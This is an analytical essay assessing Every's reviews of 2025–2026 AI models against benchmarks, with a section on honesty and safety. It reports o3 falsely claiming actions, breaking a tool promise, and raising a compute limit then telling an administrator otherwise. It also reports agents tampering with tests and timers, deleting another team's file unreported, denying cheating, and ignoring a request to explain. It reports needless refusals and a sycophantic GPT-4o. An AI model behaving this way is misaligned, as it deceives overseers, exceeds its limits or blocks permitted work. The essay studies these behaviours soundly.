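Every's harshest verdict of the summer was that Sonnet 5 could not compete in the role Anthropic gave it. Parrott argued that Anthropic sold it as the sensible middle choice but that it wasn't cheap, fast or clever enough for that, though she did not call it a bad model. At its highest effort setting, it only matched Opus 4.8 at low to medium effort, and it cost more per task. Klaassen watched it go in loops for three hours on a broken build. Tedesco asked both models to write the same follow-up email. Opus asked questions first and wrote a draft he could almost send, but Sonnet skipped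 the questions and he would have had to redo its draft line by line.

The headline claim that Sonnet 5 "impresses no one" is harsher than the testers' comments. Taylor said it handled Every's PowerPoint template without major mistakes, and he would have considered it for his own audience-simulation tool if it were cheaper. Jack Cheng, a senior editor, at first enjoyed using it to polish interfaces because Opus was too slow for that work. He lost interest when Fable came back and could do the same work quickly at low effort.

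A verdict like this depends on the price and availability of other models, and both were changing that week. Taylor compared Sonnet's price of $3 per million input tokens with the $2 he paid for Gemini, but Anthropic was charging an introductory $2 for Sonnet. Cheng thought he might want Sonnet again the following week, when Fable was due to leave his subscription plan. For a subscriber without Fable, Sonnet 5 was a more reasonable choice than the headline implied. But Every's later tests didn't support a better verdict. In September, Sonnet 5 finished last at writing a post for X, just behind Fable 5.1.

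The Opus 5 review shows a different weakness of launch-day reviews. Shipper and Parrott reported that in its first week the model argued with instructions, stopped before finishing and worked poorly with the team's existing tools. Every concluded that it could match neither Fable at its best nor Sol's ease of everyday use. Three days after publication, more of the staff compared notes at a Monday meeting. Every's account of the meeting confirmed that the model was hard to work with, and described it criticizing Natalia Quintero for owning 15 water bottles while it made an inventory of her belongings.

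But three of the staff, Shipper, Moretti and Cheng, each got good results from Opus 5 by giving it a substantial job, telling it everything it needed to know at the start, and leaving it alone. Anthropic's guide recommends the same approach. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the guide also tells developers to drop the verification instructions they wrote for earlier models, because these make Opus 5 check its work too much.

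Some of the faults in the first review therefore came from using a new model with instructions written for older ones. Those faults matter to anyone with a similar setup, but they are weak evidence of how the model will perform once people adapt. By September Every was recommending Opus 5 for briefs with strict limits and for automated editing. The July verdict was fair about what it was like to talk to Opus 5 but too pessimistic about what the model could do unattended, and Every began correcting it within days.

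Instructions tuned for a different model can also hide a new model's strengths. Moretti tested Fable 5.1 in Every's Slack assistant with instructions tuned for Opus 5, and Fable still wrote better.

### GPT-6 Astra against Fable 5.1

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1 came out. Parrott wrote that it produced writing, consulting work and designs the team wanted to keep. It used employee interviews to build Taylor an AI training course close to the one he wanted to teach. It was weak at finishing work, adding text and buttons nobody had asked for, including a breathing exercise in Klaassen's island game. Fable 5.1 did better on the complicated apps. Lee reported at the end of the week that the team was split.

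Willison noted that Astra scored 61 points on the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several evaluations. That was the same as Sol and five points fewer than Fable 5.1. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI apps, rated Astra roughly equal to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 at coding. It said Astra's real strength was operating software through the screen, which had also excited Shipper. These results fit Every's mixed verdict fairly well, although the near-tie in coding suggests Fable's advantage was narrower than "we're still keeping Fable" implies.

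Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, was much more enthusiastic. Its writers also had early access, used more than 20 billion tokens, and concluded that Astra could do the work of an AI engineer. Astra chose and trained models, labelled data, and ran 20 to 50 other agents at once. The writers calculated a price of $6 an hour, based on 33 tokens a second at $50 per million tokens, but this covers only the output of a single agent. At the same rate, 50 agents would cost about $300 an hour, and they warned that heavy parallel work costs far more than $6.

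The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Latent Space mostly tested long technical projects, and said it wrote about Astra because OpenAI had been the most generous with trial limits. It expected the same working methods to suit Fable and other leading models, so its article isn't much of a comparison. It described its replacement for the code-hosting services GitHub and Vercel as "incomplete but functional". Every had also found its apps incomplete, but its testers wanted finished products and minded more.

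### The November models

Every's September advice held up for about ten weeks. During that time, Every judged that Opus 5.5 was as powerful as Fable and cost roughly 60% less per token. Then Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new models within a few weeks.

Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, when only selected users could get it. Every called Carbon a stronger coder and a win for people already loyal to Google, but pointed out that it arrived just as Fable 5.2 raised the bar. About two weeks after Carbon took first place, O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reported that Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points. Every's lukewarm welcome was better guidance than Carbon's rank. (Fable 5.1 had scored 66 in September. Artificial Analysis had probably revised the index in between, so the two scores don't show a decline.)

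Every judged that Fable 5.2 could work unattended overnight or all weekend and return professional-grade software, but the team had to change how they worked to get the most from it. O'Shei's figures help explain why. On the index, the model took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54 per task, and it took more than four minutes to produce its first word. He recommended it for jobs that can run in the background. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who also had early access, called it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it was not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

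Every was less impressed with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a user's hardest projects and promises better results from fewer tokens. Every agreed that Astra was efficient, but only on bounded tasks, and complained about its judgment on other tasks.

The standard benchmarks barely reflected this. Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index only at its maximum effort setting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, pointed out that it tied with Astra at 62 one setting lower. The two were also level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Yet Mowshowitz found that most users' feedback on Astra was negative. He thought it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, much as Every had said of GPT-5.3 Codex in February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded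 that the company had more to do to make the models nice to work with.

Epoch's test of models on its own work is the best check on Every's verdict, because people graded the results by hand. In that test, which Epoch published in November, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, the model Every preferred. That is a large gap for two models that tie on Epoch's index. But Astra scored well above Fable 5.2 on GDPx, a benchmark that includes healthcare and insurance tasks, with most of its gains in science-heavy fields. Every's staff do little work of that kind, so their verdict may not apply to laboratory work.

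Epoch's results also temper Every's praise for Fable 5.2, because they show the model still falling short of the standard for an employee. But Epoch judged research and analysis, while Every mainly judged software, and "professional-grade" may well be a fair description of an app that the testers could run and check.

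## What do the reviews show about honesty and safety?

Every's reviewers readily notice when a model invents quotations or ignores instructions, because those faults slow their work. Their reviews are much weaker evidence about faults that are rare or hard to see. The reviewers discuss safeguards mainly as obstacles to legitimate work.

### o3's confident answers

In April 2025 Shipper described using o3 as "pretty much 100 percent pleasure, 0 percent awkward". He trusted it more than earlier models to return the correct answer instead of the first one it came up with, because it could use its tools many times before replying. When he photographed his piano and asked what song title was handwritten in his notebook, o3 cropped and enlarged the picture until it could read the title. When he asked what Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had said about AI, it searched Kelly's website,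 X and several news sources.

OpenAI's own tests gave reasons for caution. The *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the company's report on how it tested the models for safety, came out on the same day as the review. It compares o3 with OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 on two sets of factual questions. PersonQA covers public facts about people, and SimpleQA has 4,000 short questions on many subjects.

| Test | Result | o3 | o1 |
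|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Correct | 59% | 47% |
| PersonQA | Made up | 33% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | Correct | 49% | 47% |
| SimpleQA | Made up | 51% | 44% |

OpenAI explained that o3 gets more right and more wrong because it makes more claims overall. That is probably only part of the explanation. The PersonQA figures look like shares of all the questions. If so, o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%, and of the questions each model answered, o3 got about 36% wrong and o1 about 25%. Shipper could therefore have received more good answers than before and still had less reason to trust any one of them.

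Readers should treat these figures with some caution too. Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. OpenAI also didn't say alongside the results whether o3 could search the web during the tests, and web search was a large part of what impressed Shipper.

Web search would not fix false statements about the model's own actions. The research lab Transluce reported that month that o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found something similar before release. In one test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in return for administrator rights, then used it anyway. In another, an agent had 100 credits of computing time and an order not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator it had stayed within the original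 amount. Apollo strongly nudged the models towards their goals, so these cases don't show how often o3 would mislead someone like Shipper. OpenAI still thought everyday users should know about them.

Some people who used o3 for ordinary work noticed within days that it fabricated information. Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* quotes Peter Wildeford, who thought o3 seemed smarter than any other model he had used but complained that it tried to sneak fabrications into his email drafts. Mowshowitz had mentioned the problem in his own review of o3, but he admits that he had not appreciated its scope. Shipper may also have warned about it in his section on o3's limitations, but only Every's subscribers can read that section, and the part open to other readers expresses only confidence.

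### What later reviewers noticed

By 2026 Every was checking for invented material and reporting what it found. On one task, five of the 27 checkable quotations in Fable 5.1's output were not in the source. Every told readers to verify all quotations and added details. This is among the column's most useful findings about honesty, because anyone can compare a quotation with its source and Every gave the total as well as the number of failures. The rate comes from a single task, though, and could be quite different on a shorter or simpler one.

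Besides overrunning set limits, Fable 5.1 returned a web page's HTML code when Mike Taylor had asked for the simpler Markdown format. More worryingly, Klaassen said the model ignored him and carried on when he asked, "Can you explain what you're doing?" He was running it at extra-high effort, where it hands parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of the model that work alongside it.

Every's two accounts of this don't quite match. In the summary near the top of the review, Shipper asks the model to stop and explain, but in the detailed account, Klaassen asks only for an explanation. The difference matters because a model that ignores an order to stop is more dangerous than one that is slow to answer a question. Every also didn't establish whether the model or the coding app was at fault. It recommended that users set a budget before they start, which limits the damage in either case.

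The stories about Sol are more reassuring. Parrott reported that it refused to push code (send its changes to the shared copy of a project) until Shipper gave permission. On another job, a lengthy test exposed a leak in Sol's own code, and Sol repaired it instead of weakening the test. Weakening the test would have been reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the check on its work without doing the work properly. In both stories, Sol behaved well when it could have behaved badly, which is more informative than a general impression of honesty. But each incident happened once, and Codex hid much of Sol's activity from the testers.

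Parrott checked Anthropic's claims that Sonnet 5 hallucinated less than Sonnet 4.6, was less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and refused unsafe tasks more reliably. She wrote that the last two claims held up better than the first, because the team still caught the model inventing things or misreading its sources. That doesn't refute the first claim, since a model can hallucinate less than its predecessor and still do it often. Testing the claim would have required giving both models the same tasks and counting the hallucinations.

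The faults Every's testers notice are much like those other users report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of them, reward hacking for 6% and tampering with tests for 1.2%. Nobody has verified the complaints. Overeager behaviour may be that much more common, but it is also much easier to see. A user notices 43 quotations where there should be 12, but has to look for an altered test to find it.

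### Safeguards as an inconvenience

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked some requests involving cybersecurity and biology and sent most of them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had declared Mythos, an earlier model, too dangerous for public use. Parrott and Shipper explained this to readers and called the new restrictions "bad news for Dan and his health-tracking habits".

The later reviews took a similar view. Shipper was pleased that Fable 5.1 accepted security-related coding work that Fable 5 had refused, and said such refusals were "way down". Klaassen found that the model less often mistook routine programming for security work. It refused him once, when he wanted it to log in with a test password, which he called "a bit extra". Fable 5 had required Anthropic to store prompts and responses for 30 days. Every welcomed a new option for business customers to have none stored,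 but did not discuss why Anthropic had wanted the data. Parrott treated the government's review of Sol as a painful loss of access and did not explain what the officials were checking.

Needless refusals are a real fault, and people with ordinary jobs are well placed to report them. But Every's testers were using the models for their own legitimate work, so they couldn't tell whether a model had become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones or had just become more lax. Every's explanation was that Fable 5.1 trusts the user's judgment more about what counts as a security risk, which would also help an attacker.

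A proper test measures both how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it gives unsafe answers to harmful ones. OpenAI reported that o3 complied with 84% of the harmless requests in one set and avoided unsafe answers to 92% of a difficult set of harmful ones. Outsiders can also test for unsafe answers. For the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, researchers try to get past models' safeguards through conversation. They estimate a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical weapons in one attempt, compared with 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

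Every was open about this gap when it repeated Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 kept to its boundaries better than Mythos 5. It wrote, "We didn't run those safety tests," and described Klaassen's trouble with interruptions instead. A week of ordinary work could not contribute much more than that.

### Why a week of use misses rare faults

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each model repeatedly through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the model cheated. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Fable 5.2 and 14.1% for Opus 5.

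If a model cheats with the same probability *p* on every run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cheating in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Fable 5.2 over 20 runs, that is 0.959²⁰, or about 43%.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of no cheating in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 85% | 373 |
| Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 43% | 72 |
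| Opus 5 | 14.1% | 5% | 20 |

This illustration doesn't estimate what Every's testers would have seen, because their tasks were different from Gray Swan's and the rates are uncertain. Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The chance of 20 clean runs would be 79% at the low end of that range and 20% at the high end. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

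The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the rate is constant. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would average 4%, but a tester whose work never resembled that scenario would never see it cheat, however long the test lasted. METR found that o3's cheating was similarly uneven. It tried to reward hack in roughly 1% of all task attempts, but when asked to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, it successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 attempts, in some cases by altering the timer.

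When agents work together, their runs may not be independent either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested more than 20,000 agents and found that cheating spreads between them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating that spreads comes in clusters, so a tester is more likely to see either none or a lot.

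Every's testers almost certainly did more than 20 runs with some models. Klaassen put 1.8 billion tokens through Fable 5.1 in one day, which gave the model many chances to misbehave. But nobody can read that much output, and testers can only report the cheating they notice. If they caught only half of Fable 5.2's cheating, the chance of noticing none in 20 runs would rise from 43% to 66%.

Asking a model whether it cheated won't necessarily get a true answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do.

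A model can also follow rules that are easy to check and still cheat. Opus 5 kept to every limit that Every set, but in Gray Swan's tests it cheated more than three times as often as Fable 5.2. A client can count the words in a hotel recommendation but may not notice a deleted file for weeks.

### When OpenAI overruled its own testers

Measurements can also miss faults that people notice. On April 25, 2025, nine days after the o3 review, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

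OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this got through. The company's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some experienced model designers, who had tried it in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the update because of the good results, and later admitted that this was the wrong call. It promised to block future launches over concerns like the designers', even when the measurements look good.

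Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the vibe checks. The AI newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic. It pointed out that odd models are common during development and that it is hard to say what is wrong with them, so relying on a tester's judgment feels risky.

The episode is good evidence that informal testing can detect a fault before anyone has a way to measure it. It is weaker evidence that companies should generally trust their testers' unease, because we don't know how often OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless.

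We learn even less about Every from it. OpenAI's testers knew the company's written rules for model behaviour thoroughly and were looking for departures from them, while Every's testers are customers with work to finish. Every's column is built around launches, and OpenAI didn't announce this update in advance. One of the measurements that misled OpenAI was whether users liked the model, which is close to what Every asks far fewer people in the Reach Test.

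A test of what people like can count against a model that disagrees with them. Parrott accepted that Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic, but she found it too stubborn and too opinionated. Two months later, she praised Fable 5.1 for being much less obstinate. Sonnet 5 may well have been stubborn when it was wrong, but a writer with a deadline has a reason to prefer a model that gives way even when it is right.
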